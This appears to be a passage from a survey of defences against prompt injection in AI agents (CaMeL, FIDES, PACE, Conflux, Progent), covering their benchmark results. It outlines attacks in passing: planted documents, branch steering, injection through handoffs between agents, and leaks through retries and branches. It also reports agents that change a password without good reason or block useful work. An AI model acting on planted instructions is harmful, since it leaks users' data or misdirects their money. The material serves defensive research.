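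### Writing policies and approving exceptions

The CaMeL researchers say they have not fully solved prompt injection. Their first concern is that users have to specify security policies and keep them up to date. Willison writes that this makes him "deeply nervous" because he has trouble thinking through such policies himself, despite two decades of work in application security.

A strict policy produces many approval requests, and the researchers warn that users may tire of them, as Claude Code's users did. Loosening the policy reduces both the number of requests and the protection.

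CaMeL also can't verify that what it shows the user is true. In the folder task, the planted document might make the quarantined model report a wrong total or a false account number. No tool call would break a policy, and the user might then pay the wrong account by hand. Willison warned in 2023 that an assistant built on his two-model design could still pass on text that persuades a user to give away private data.

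### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

A program written in advance works well when the user's request determines the steps. CaMeL could add up the invoices with a loop that extracts the amount from each file. It could also handle a request to ask the accountant about any invoice above a certain amount, because the planning model can write that condition before the system reads any invoices.

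"Do whatever the accountant's letter asks" is different, because the steps are in the letter, which the planning model can't read. Wang and colleagues therefore class CaMeL among the defences that support only tasks with fixed steps. Much programming work doesn't have fixed steps either, because the agent runs a test, reads the error and uses it to decide which file to open next.

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how much planning in advance reduces task completion when no policies block any actions. They used 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a test in which a main agent delegates work on industrial equipment to specialised agents. Protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, lost 13.4 points. In most of the failures, the agent needed an extra step that became apparent only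 after it had seen some data. In others, a tool had no data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the program continued without adjusting for the change.

The loss is smaller for stronger models, which suggests that better planning will reduce the problem, but no planner can anticipate every instruction in a letter it hasn't seen. AutoDojo's attacks succeeded most often on requests that depend on such instructions, so CaMeL gives up some of the work that other agents do least safely.

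A planning model may try to get around the restriction. Garby and colleagues gave CaMeL a task that said to follow a file's instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program that read the instructions and carried them out, using a separate branch for each tool. The program followed a plan made in advance, but it let the file choose the actions. With the policies off, an attack succeeded this way in two runs.

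### Leaks that the labels miss

CaMeL can leak private information even when a program never copies it. Suppose a program starts with a public note that reads "balance low" and changes it only if a private bank balance is high. Anyone who sees the unchanged note learns that the balance is low. But CaMeL's interpreter labels the note private only when it makes the change, so the unchanged note still counts as public. Garby and colleagues show that an attacker could use this weakness to get private information past a policy. They also found text operations that made an untrusted value count as trusted.

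Retries can also leak private data. When a program fails, CaMeL has the planning model write a new one, and ordinary code outside the interpreter manages these attempts. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on private data, so each attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact. One fact is rarely serious, but enough retries could reveal a whole secret. CaMeL censors the error messages it sends back to the planning model, which reduces the leak but has not been proven to close it.

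The CaMeL researchers demonstrated indirect leaks in their own system and called a formal treatment a "crucial direction" for later work. Garby and colleagues pursued this with LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. They gave a computer-checked proof that private or untrusted inputs can't influence what they shouldn't, except through whether a program finishes. Their agent, Randori, first tests its program on invented data, where it can correct errors without learning anything private. Only then does it work with the real accounts.

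With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of 48 banking runs (75%) with its protections always on. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both on a task that told the agent to pay as a file instructed. For such tasks, Randori's planning model can add an exception that treats the file's contents as trusted. Removing these exceptions blocked the attack but reduced the completed runs with another model, Qwen3.7-plus, from 36 to 30. Garby and colleagues tested only banking tasks, so Randori may do less well on more varied work.

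### Agents that operate a screen

An agent that operates a desktop usually looks at the screen after each action to decide what to do next, but CaMeL's planning model can't see the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planning model instead writes a program with branches for whatever might appear. At each branch, a quarantined vision model describes the screen, and another model checks the description against a condition, such as whether a cookie notice is visible. The interpreter then follows the matching branch.

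These programs are much longer than the ones for AgentDojo:

| Average per program | AgentDojo | Screen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 52 | 213 |
| Tool calls | 5 | 41 |
| Branches | 4 | 40 |

Foerster and colleagues report that the system keeps up to 57% of the performance of a leading model. Of the 109 automatically scored tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without CaMeL, the protected version completed 62 (57%) within five attempts, but only 31 (28%) on the first. The 57% figure applies only if someone can tell which attempt worked and the failed ones did no harm. On a real computer, a failed attempt may already have changed or deleted files.

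The paper also reports an improvement of up to 19% for small open models. That figure seems to compare three attempts with CaMeL to one without it. With CaMeL, the small model UI-TARS completed 51 tasks on its first attempt, compared with 60 without it.

The protected agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected one. A version that called the planning model again after every step, without showing it the screen's contents, used 29.6 times as many.

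Policies are also much harder to apply to a screen. A policy can check the recipient of an email, but a click might log the user in or delete a file, depending on what is at that spot. Foerster and colleagues therefore ran the system without policies and looked for "branch steering" attacks, which use the program's own branches. A fake cookie notice in an advertisement could make the agent take its normal branch for closing such notices and end up on the attacker's site. As defenses, they tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and using a second vision model to check the first one's reading of the screen. Attacks got past both, and the second model raised the token cost to 6.57 times that of the unprotected agent.

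An attacker still can't add steps to the program, which makes most thefts harder. But if the task already includes deleting files or sending money, the attacker can try to make the program take that branch.

### Teams of agents

Many products now let one agent hand parts of a job to others, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's protection can fail during these handoffs. They built a team of three agents, each using CaMeL without policies, and asked the team to send a colleague a summary of some fictional job applications. The main agent got the applications from a database agent and put the summary into its instructions for a messaging agent. The messaging agent treats instructions from the main agent as trusted, so its planning model read a line that an attacker had planted in the database. The messaging agent then sent the summary to both the colleague and an outside address.

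None of the agents had broken its own rules. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that any team of agents has the same weakness if the agents call one another as tools, at least one tool returns untrusted data, and the agents are flexible enough to use what they receive in later requests.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each message between agents two parts: instructions, which the receiving planning model can read, and data, which it can't. The interpreter refuses to send instructions that depend on the output of any tool. They tested this on a version of AgentDojo for teams, with 949 attack cases for each of five models:

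| Protection | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0% |

Ordinary CaMeL had already stopped nearly all of these attacks, and GPT-5.5 resisted every one without any protection. The fixed attacks were not designed to exploit the gap between agents, so the 0.2% is weak evidence of what an attacker who knows about the gap could achieve. Closing the gap reduced task completion only slightly. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL lowered the completion rate by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

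### Checking the whole program before it runs

CaMeL checks each tool call against its policies only when the program reaches that call, so a policy that blocks the last call leaves the user with a half-finished job. Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT examines the program before it runs, using software that works through every path the program could take. If a path breaks a rule, the planning model receives a description of the problem and tries to repair the program.

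This also allows rules about the order of actions. For example, a rule could require the program to call a backup tool before any tool that deletes a person's files. The rule would apply to the planning model's own mistakes as well as to attacks, but it could ensure only that the program calls the backup tool, not that the backup works.

Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven rules for a security team's agent and seven programs that each broke one of them. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers deliberately chose rules that CaMeL's policies can't easily express, so the result illustrates what CaMeLoT adds but doesn't measure how often it would help.

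Some facts are available only while the program runs, such as who currently has access to a shared file. CaMeLoT could fully reproduce 22 of the 28 CaMeL policies for AgentDojo's tools that concern trusted sources, and it leaves the rest to CaMeL's own checks. It also simplifies loops to examine every path, so it will sometimes reject a safe program.

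## FIDES: labels that follow private and untrusted data

FIDES, a research system from Microsoft, labels the data an agent reads and uses the labels to decide which tool calls to allow. CaMeL also labels values, but its planning model must write a whole program before the system reads anything untrusted. FIDES keeps the ordinary agent loop, so the model can choose each step after the previous one finishes. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the design and reports tests on AgentDojo.

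### The lattice rule

File permissions control who may open a file, but not where its contents go afterwards. Information-flow control restricts where the contents may go, using labels that stay with the data. Denning set out the general rule in 1976 in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*.

Denning writes A → B if data labelled A may flow to a place labelled B, and A ⊕ B for the label of anything made from data labelled A and data labelled B. A program may put the combined data in a place labelled C only if:

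A ⊕ B → C

The combined label must be the least strict one that is at least as strict as both A and B, so combined data can go only where each of its parts could have gone separately. Labels that can always be combined this way form a lattice.

Denning's examples concern secrecy, such as the military levels from unclassified to top secret, but the rule works for trust too. A FIDES label has one part for secrecy and one for trust. Private data may not flow to a public place, and untrusted data may not flow to a trusted one, but the reverse flows are allowed.

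Suppose an agent writes a summary from a trusted private file and an untrusted public web page. The label of the summary is:

(trusted, private) ⊕ (untrusted, public) = (untrusted, private)

The summary is private because of the file and untrusted because of the web page, which makes it more restricted than either source.

FIDES can also replace the labels "public" and "private" with a list of permitted readers. If Alice and Bob may read one file, and Bob and Carol may read another, only Bob may read text made from both.

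### How FIDES uses the labels

1. When a tool returns a result, the software around the tool labels it, either as a whole or field by field. An email's date could be trusted, for example, and its body untrusted.
2. The agent's conversation has a label of its own, which starts as trusted and public. When a result enters the conversation, FIDES combines the two labels, and whatever the model writes next carries the combined label.
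3. If a result would make the conversation's label stricter, FIDES puts it in a hidden variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it.
4. If the model needs to know something about the hidden data, it can put a question to a second model that has no tools. The answer goes into another hidden variable. The first model can open that variable, but this changes the conversation's label.
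5. Before each tool call, a deterministic check compares the labels with the policy for that tool.

Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. The trust policy allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if untrusted data has not influenced it. The secrecy policy allows the agent to send data only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

FIDES can also limit the second model's answer to yes or no, or to a choice from a fixed list, and record the limit in the label. Suppose the user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. A yes-or-no answer about whether there is a request cannot contain planted instructions, so a policy can let the agent act on it even though it came from an untrusted email. An attacker could still cause a false "yes" and an unwanted calendar entry.

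### Emailing a summary of a private file

Suppose the user asks the agent to summarise a trusted salary file that only the user and Alice may read, and to email the summary to Alice. The agent reads the file, and FIDES hides the contents in a variable because their list of readers is narrower than the conversation's. The second model writes the summary, and FIDES stores it in another hidden variable with the same two readers. The agent then calls the email tool with Alice's address and the variable's name. Alice is on the list, so FIDES sends the email.

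If the agent gives an outsider's address instead, the call breaks the secrecy policy. Whether FIDES refuses it depends on how the developer combined the two policies. The email policy used in the tests allows the call if the conversation is still trusted. Costa and colleagues reason that no attacker could have influenced the call in that case, so the user probably intended it.

| Recipient | Tested policy, trusted conversation | Tested policy, untrusted conversation | Secrecy policy without exceptions |
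|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Sent | Sent | Sent |
| Outsider | Sent | Refused | Refused |

The exception is useful because people need to send private files to new recipients, but it offers no protection against the model's own errors. An agent that had read no untrusted text would still leak the salaries if it picked the wrong address from the user's contacts. FIDES also treats everything the user types as trusted, so under this policy it would not have stopped the leak in Anthropic's February exercise. The tested policy for deleting files would not have prevented a loss like the one in September either, because it allows any deletion that the agent requests from a trusted conversation.

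### Attacks stopped and tasks completed

Costa and colleagues used two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, and averaged the results over five runs. In the attack tests, which used GPT-4o and one of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent. FIDES let 21 through with its checks off and none with them on. These counts exclude cases the researchers thought AgentDojo had misjudged and cases their policies deliberately allowed.

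An ordinary agent with labels and the same checks, but no hidden variables, also stopped every attack. The checks therefore provide the security, and the hidden variables let the agent do more work without failing them. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, giving AgentDojo's four settings equal weight:

| Agent | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 84% | 84% |
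| Ordinary agent with labels and checks | 42% | 44% |
| FIDES with checks | 50% | 61% |

In the paper's summary of its findings, hiding data lowers task completion by only 6.3%, but this figure is for o1 with the checks off. With the checks on, which the protection requires, the loss is about 23 percentage points.

Whether FIDES can do a task depends mainly on what the agent has to learn from untrusted data:

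- **Nothing.** To forward three emails to a colleague, the agent can pass them on unread in hidden variables.
- **Content, but not the next step.** To send a summary of the emails, the agent can have the second model write it.
- **The next step.** To do whatever a file asks, the agent has to read the file. That makes the conversation untrusted, and the checks then block most consequential actions.

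A yes-or-no answer would let FIDES complete some of the tasks whose next step depends on untrusted data, but the researchers did not test this feature. Such tasks make up 5% of AgentDojo's workspace setting and 10% of its travel setting, but over 40% of banking and Slack. With o1, FIDES completed 56% of the banking tasks and 54% of the Slack tasks, almost exactly the share whose next step does not depend on untrusted data. A better model would therefore add little in those two settings unless the policies changed. In the workspace setting, FIDES completed 65% of the tasks, but even the unprotected agent completed only 70%, so the model was the main limit.

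The labels don't prevent errors in the model's judgement. In one banking task, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the transaction descriptions, but the agent decided that one transaction was suspicious just because the amount was large, and changed the password. The policy allowed the change because the conversation was still labelled as trusted.

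The zero result in the attack tests is also weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers labelled a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels matched the attacks perfectly. For payments, the tested policy checked whether the decision to pay was trusted, but not the labels of the payment details. An attacker who changed the account number in a bill might therefore redirect the money. Requiring a trusted account number would also block payment of genuine bills, as with the payment rule discussed earlier.

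With FIDES, as with CaMeL, planted text can still change what the user reads. For example, one AgentDojo attack makes the agent praise a particular hotel. But FIDES keeps the untrusted label on such text, so an application could warn the user.

In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that FIDES was available as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, its software for building agents.

### Why labels spread

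Under Denning's rule, combining data can make a label stricter but never looser. Suppose the agent in the folder task reads the emailed document and the password file directly into its conversation. The conversation is now untrusted, and only the user may read anything made from it. The agent can't email the accountant about an unrelated invoice, even if the email would contain nothing from either file. *APPA* (2026) describes this as a collapse to the strictest label. It cut the share of Slack tasks that Costa and colleagues' ordinary agent completed with GPT-4o from 93% without checks to 20% with them.

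Hidden variables delay the spread of labels because data kept out of the conversation doesn't change the conversation's label. But the model then has to work with data it can't see. GPT-4o sometimes confused variable names or made the conversation untrusted by reading data it didn't need.

*Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that instead tries to drop the labels of documents that an answer doesn't need. Suppose a search returns a trusted page and an untrusted one, and both give the population of New York. The system first writes an answer using both pages. It then measures how likely the model is to give the same answer from the trusted page alone. If the answer is nearly as likely as it was with both pages, the system discards it, writes a new one from the trusted page, and labels the new answer trusted.

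The method is safe because the system writes the answer again using only trusted text. If the system is wrong about which page mattered, or an attacker misleads it, the new answer may be worse, but its label will still be correct.

In a test with 40 hand-written agent conversations, a less strict label was possible in 20. The method found it in 17 of these with a small Llama 2 model and 19 with a larger one. On 647 questions about news articles, it found the less strict label for 57% with the small model and 39% with the larger one. The agent result comes from very few cases, so the news result is probably a better guide to harder material. The method also needs extra model calls, and an attacker can keep the label strict by adding distracting text.

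Nobody has a general way to tell which inputs shaped a model's output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this an open problem and says that, for now, the output has to carry the labels of all the inputs. *GIF* (2026) proposes measuring how much each part of the input shifts the model's output, so that a policy can ignore very small effects. That would let the agent do more than the lattice rule allows, but whoever sets the threshold must decide how much leakage is acceptable.

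### Leaks through the agent's choices

Like CaMeL, FIDES can leak private data without copying it. Denning calls this an implicit flow. Suppose the agent sends a supplier a standard public notice only when the user's private bank balance is low. The notice contains nothing private, but the supplier can infer from its arrival that the balance is low. FIDES can miss this leak because its secrecy policy checks the data a call sends, not the decision to make the call.

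Costa and colleagues accept the gap because they think closing it would mean banning almost every publicly visible action after the agent has read anything private. They expect such leaks to be limited, but small leaks can add up, as with CaMeL's retries. Garby and colleagues warn that leaks through control flow can be made efficient when a program can treat data as instructions, as an agent does.

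Denning describes an old remedy, a machine proposed by Fenton that labels the program's current position as well as its data. When the program enters a branch that depends on a secret, every action in the branch counts as secret. *SPA* (2026) applies this to agents by checking a plan before it runs. In the supplier example, the notice would take on the label of the bank balance, and the check would reject the plan. This closes the leak, but it also stops the agent from warning suppliers when money is short, even if the user wants it to.

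### When a source has the wrong label

Everything above depends on correct labels, which Siddiqui and colleagues assume are available. Some labels are easy to get, since a company's mail server can mark messages from outside and many document systems already record who may read a file. Other labels are guesses, as when Costa and colleagues treat an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, although one of them may have forwarded it.

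Files in a personal folder are harder to label because a file saved from an email looks like any other. *Flowsh* (2026), a command shell for agents, keeps labels for local files between sessions and gives any unlabelled file a default label chosen by the user. If the default is "untrusted", reading most files on an ordinary disk will restrict the agent. If it is "trusted", the planted document in the folder of invoices will pass as the user's own work. *Flowsh* also gives each file a single label, so one paragraph pasted from a stranger should make a whole report untrusted.

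A wrong trust label can defeat both of FIDES's policies at once. If FIDES labels the planted document as trusted, reading it doesn't make the conversation untrusted. The document's instructions might then lead the agent to email the password file to a stranger. Even if the password file has the right secrecy label, the tested email policy ignores that label when the conversation is trusted. A secrecy policy without exceptions would still stop the leak. Labeling a harmless file private or untrusted is a safer mistake, since it only blocks useful work.

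Costa and colleagues suggest that a system could upgrade a document to "trusted" if an injection detector finds nothing in it. They warn against relying on this too much, and the adaptive attacks on detectors are a good reason never to do it for files that can trigger payments or deletions. *APPA* handles unlabelled tools more carefully. It records their results as unresolved and lets an approved procedure assign a label later, up to a preset limit.

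### PACE: checking the effect against the request

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks both where data came from and whether the user's request authorised the effect, immediately before each tool call. The first check traces whether private or untrusted data can reach an unsafe action, and breaks any such path, usually by blocking the call. The second compares what the call would do, and to which target, with permissions that PACE derives from the user's request alone. A request to summarise invoices gives no permission to send email, so the second check would refuse to email the password file, whatever the file's label.

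In tests on eight benchmarks with three models, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in 14. On AgentDojo, the worst group of attacks succeeded 100% of the time against an undefended GPT-5.6 model and 8.1% of the time with PACE. Task completion fell from 73.8% to 72.1%. PACE did less well on InjecAgent, another injection benchmark, where 30.8% of the worst attacks still succeeded against the same model.

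Li and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, with up to 50 attempts for each of 30 AgentDojo cases. It succeeded in 21 cases without a defence and in none with PACE, though the PACE result is consistent with a true success rate of up to 11.4%. The test used one model and only attacks that needed something the user hadn't authorised.

A further experiment with the Qwen-3.8-27B model turned the checks on separately. These are the results for two of the benchmarks:

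| Checks | AgentDojo: attacks succeeded | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% | 25.0% | 66.7% |
| Data paths only | 0% | 13.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Request permissions only | 0% | 64.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
| Full system | 0% | 67.2% | 0% | 33.3% |

Following data paths alone stopped the attacks mostly by preventing the agent from completing its tasks. Checking the effects against the request was nearly as safe and far more useful. The full system still halved task completion on this sample of AgentDyn, so the researchers' main claim that PACE lowers task completion by at most three points holds for the full benchmarks but not for every mix of tasks.

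The tested version is also less strict than the version proved secure. It can restore a call that the data-path check blocked if the request permits the effect, and it can alter a call without checking the result again. Its search for private values can miss text that the model has paraphrased or translated.

Li and colleagues tested FIDES on WASP, a benchmark of web tasks. With all three models, attacks succeeded more often against FIDES than against an undefended agent, for example 23.8% against 4.8% with GPT-5.6. A check that only refuses calls shouldn't make attacks more successful, so the labels or policies may have suited these tasks badly, or FIDES may have been adapted to the benchmark incorrectly. The result suggests that FIDES is hard to move to a new setting, but it is weak evidence against the design itself.

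### Conflux: using the permissions of everyone involved

*Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) replaces the trust label with the names of the people whose information influenced an action. It allows the action only if the organisation's existing permissions would let every one of those people take it. In the paper's example, Ava asks an agent to update a customer record with a status from Ben's report. The agent may do so only if both Ava and Ben may update that record. If a stranger's document has also influenced the agent, Conflux blocks the update because the stranger isn't permitted to make it.

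This is a formal version of David C's recommendation that an agent keep only the privileges of the person whose text it reads. An organisation doesn't need to write a separate set of label policies.

Each new source can only reduce what the agent may do, so the order of its tasks matters. If the agent reads the stranger's document first, it can't update the record afterward, but it can do both if it updates the record first. Conflux includes a method for planning the order, though Buckley and Schroeder de Witt have tested it only on simplified models, not with a working agent.

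The rule provably prevents any action that one of the recorded people could not have taken, provided the record includes everyone who influenced the agent. If Ava copies an attacker's text into a new document and the system records only Ava as its author, the record omits the attacker. It can also omit someone who controls which messages reach the agent without writing any of them. Separate rules govern messages, so the proof does not rule out leaks by email.

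Buckley and Schroeder de Witt measured the effect of the records on 351 invented cases, without a language model. In 208 of them the agent could do the job safely, and in 48 it was open to attack:

| People whose permissions count | Safe jobs wrongly refused | Vulnerable cases that went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the person making the request | 0 of 208 | 48 of 48 |
| Everyone who might have written the data | 35 of 208 | 0 of 48 |
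| Everyone who actually contributed | 0 of 208 | 0 of 48 |

Accurate records removed all the wrong refusals without letting any attack through, but these cases test only the rule. The researchers' AgentDojo runs covered only tasks in which the agent reads data, so no published test has measured how well Conflux stops a working agent from taking a harmful action, or how much useful work it would block.

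## Progent: rules checked before every tool call

Progent is a research system that checks each tool call against a list of rules before the harness runs it. The rules cover only the tool's name and its arguments, the values the model supplies, such as a file path or an email address. Unlike FIDES and Conflux, Progent doesn't track where data came from, so developers can add it to an existing agent with few changes. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents the system as a way to enforce least privilege for each task.

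Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool under certain conditions. A condition can require an exact value, a value from a list, a number below some limit, or text that matches a pattern. Progent applies the forbidding rules first, then the allowing ones, and refuses any call that matches no rule. Ordinary code does all of this, so the check is deterministic.

### A policy for the folder task

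Suppose the agent has separate tools for listing, reading, writing and deleting files and for sending email. The user asks for a summary of the invoices in `C:\Invoices`, saved in the same folder. Four rules are enough:

1. Forbid reading `C:\Invoices\passwords.txt`.
2. Allow listing the contents of `C:\Invoices`.
3. Allow reading any file whose path begins with `C:\Invoices\`.
4. Allow writing to `C:\Invoices\summary.txt`.

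| Tool call | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | Allowed | Rule 3 |
| Read the password file | Refused | Rule 1, which comes before rule 3 |
| Save the summary | Allowed | Rule 4 |
| Overwrite an invoice | Refused | Rule 4 names a different file |
| Delete a "duplicate" invoice | Refused | No rule covers deletion |
| Email the invoices to anyone | Refused | No rule covers email |

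The agent can still read the emailed document and be misled by the instructions in it, but Progent blocks the email the agent then tries to send, however persuasive the text was. Progent also blocks the deletion if the model misread the request, whereas the deletion policy tested with FIDES would have allowed that deletion.

The September deletion shows two weaknesses in this policy. Progent's conditions test the path as the model wrote it, so a permitted call could follow a junction in the folder to a file somewhere else, unless the tool checks the real location. Progent would also check the call that starts a script but not the files the script then deletes, so an agent that can run scripts would still need a sandbox.

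### Refusals and changes to the rules

When Progent blocks a call, it can stop the agent, ask the user what to do, or return a message to the agent. By default, it returns a message that gives the reason, repeats the user's request, and tells the agent to try something else.

The rules can also change during a task, because an agent often finds out partway through what it needs to do. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first, the rules allow the agent only to find that email. The email asks for a summary of the user's recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account, so the agent now needs permission to read email and post to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the rules can narrow again to allow posts only to that name.

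A language model proposes these changes, and ordinary code decides what happens to each proposal. If A(P) is the set of all tool calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The new policy must not allow any call that the old one refused. An SMT solver, a program that can determine whether a logical statement holds for every possible value, checks this. A policy that fails the check is an expansion and needs approval, either from a person or through a setting chosen beforehand. The agent's permissions can therefore only shrink between approvals.

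Users and organisations can add fixed rules that override the model's rules. The rule against reading the password file should be one of these fixed rules, so that no later proposal can remove it.

### Rules from people and rules from a model

Rules written by people don't depend on a model's judgement, but someone has to anticipate what each task needs. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes writing them by hand as error-prone. It would also be impractical to write four rules before every request to summarise a folder. Progent therefore normally has a language model draft the policy from the user's request and the list of tools.

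When a model writes the rules, safety again depends on the model's judgment, which the rules were supposed to prevent. Progent's check is deterministic, but it enforces whatever the model wrote. If the model takes "summarise this folder" to include tidying it, the rules will allow deletion, and Progent will let the agent delete invoices. However, an attacker can't influence the first draft, because the model writes it before the agent reads the folder.

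Later policy drafts are riskier because the model writes them after seeing tool results, which may contain planted text. Progent first asks the model, without showing it the new result, whether the rules might need to change, and requests a new policy only if the answer is yes. The solver then catches any expansion, but someone still has to decide whether the user would want it. The guarantee is lost if a setting or a tired user approves every expansion.

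### Results on two benchmarks

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o as both the agent and the drafting model. On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench, another injection benchmark with ten kinds of agent, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. They report that the agents completed about as many tasks as they did without Progent on both benchmarks.

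In these tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically, which the researchers chose as the worst case, to represent a careless user. The solver's guarantee therefore didn't apply, and the 1.0% mostly measures how well GPT-4o drafts rules. Other settings on AgentDojo help to separate the effect of the drafting from that of the guarantee. With the first draft fixed for the whole task, the rate was 2.5%. Refusing every expansion gave the lowest rate of the automatic settings, and human review of every draft and expansion brought it to 0%.

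The human-review result assumes a reviewer who never grants unrestricted payments and rejects any expansion that adds a malicious address. Claude Code's users approve nearly all permission prompts, so they may not be that careful. Only 6% of the proposed changes were expansions, which would keep the number of prompts low. But few AgentDojo tasks require an agent to change its plan, and tasks that do would probably produce more expansions.

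Most of the attacks that still worked on Agent Security Bench used tools with names and descriptions that closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Handwritten rules also reduced the attack success rate on this benchmark to 0%, but the people who wrote them used knowledge that the model lacked when drafting its own rules. Shi and colleagues doubt that even a person could spot the malicious tools without already knowing which tools to trust.

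They also left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a particular hotel. The exclusion is defensible, since an attacker who controls the hotel's description can mislead human customers too. But the 1.0% doesn't cover such attacks, and Progent could not have stopped them, because the agent had permission to book a hotel.

### Attacks aimed at the drafting model

An attacker who knows how Progent works can write text that targets the drafting model as well as the agent. Shi and colleagues tried three such attacks, again with every expansion approved, and the success rate rose only slightly.

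In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues ran an independent test with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both the agent and the drafting model. They wrote an adapted attack that presented the harmful action as a routine step the user had already authorised. They used the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo settings and ran the whole test three times:

| Setting | No defence | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adapted attack |
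|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adapted attack succeeded less often overall than the fixed one, even though it was designed to beat the defence. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that its milder wording persuaded the agent less often, so the low success rate may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. They did not test automatically optimised attacks, or attacks that use only permitted actions, which are the obvious way around a list of rules.

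The sample is also very small. The Slack result comes from 40 cases, so 10.8% is about four successful attacks per run and 4.2% is fewer than two. The three runs gave similar results, but they repeated the same cases with randomness minimised, so their agreement doesn't show that the results would hold for other tasks. Workspace attacks never worked even without a defence, because the small model ignored the planted text while answering simple questions. Excluding Workspace, the averages would be 38.7%, 6.4% and 4.0%. A stronger agent might carry out attacks better, and a stronger drafting model might be harder to fool.

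The researchers work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds its own security tools on the same principle, but they openly acknowledge these limits. They also report that, with the protection, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1% and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls.

Ma and colleagues provide broader evidence. They tested Progent on five models in three AgentDojo settings, using AutoDojo to adapt the attacks automatically:

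| Model | Attacks, no defence (fixed) | Attacks, Progent (fixed) | Attacks, Progent (adaptive) | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.6% | 8.2% | 7.7% | 66.7% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.9% | 1.8% | 1.5% | 77.2% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.4% | 1.5% | 3.6% | 63.2% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 22.6% | 2.8% | 4.6% | 89.5% | 78.9% |
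| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3% | 0% | 0.5% | 70.2% | 63.2% |

Progent resisted attacks much better than the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, though it faced a less well-informed attacker. The measured success rates for adaptive attacks are probably too low, because AutoDojo prepared its attacks against a copy of Progent with a different drafting model. Open-ended requests were also less safe with DeepSeek-v4-Flash than in the overall figures, as 5 of the 24 adaptive attacks on the most open requests succeeded.

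### The AgentDyn retest

AgentDojo's tasks suit systems that decide early what an agent may do, because few of them require the agent to revise its plan. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) count only 6 out of 97 that do. They wrote 60 tasks about shopping, managing code and daily life that all require the agent to revise its plan. In each one, the agent has to follow at least one legitimate instruction that it finds while working, such as a request to enter a code sent by email. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, twice as many as AgentDojo's, and offer the agent about 33 tools.

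They tested Progent and CaMeL with twelve models, using a fixed attack. These are the results for five of them:

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, Progent | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attacks succeeded, no defence | Attacks succeeded, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 6.7% | 0% | 37.8% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 25.0% | 0% | 20.6% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.7% | 16.7% | 0% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
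| Kimi-K2.5 | 71.7% | 28.3% | 0% | 11.7% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 18.3% | 11.7% | 0% | 14.6% | 11.2% |

CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the twelve models, and no attack succeeded against it. These tasks all depend on instructions that its planning model can't access. The set-up may also have contributed. Ma and colleagues left CaMeL out of their own AgentDyn tests because it would need extensive policies written for each setting.

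Progent's losses are more surprising because it is supposed to adapt. Li and colleagues found that the drafting model had trouble assigning the right permissions when there were many tools, and that its errors accumulated until Progent blocked almost everything useful. The design seems to encourage this, because Progent applies tighter policies automatically, even mistaken ones, but counts restoring a lost permission as an expansion.

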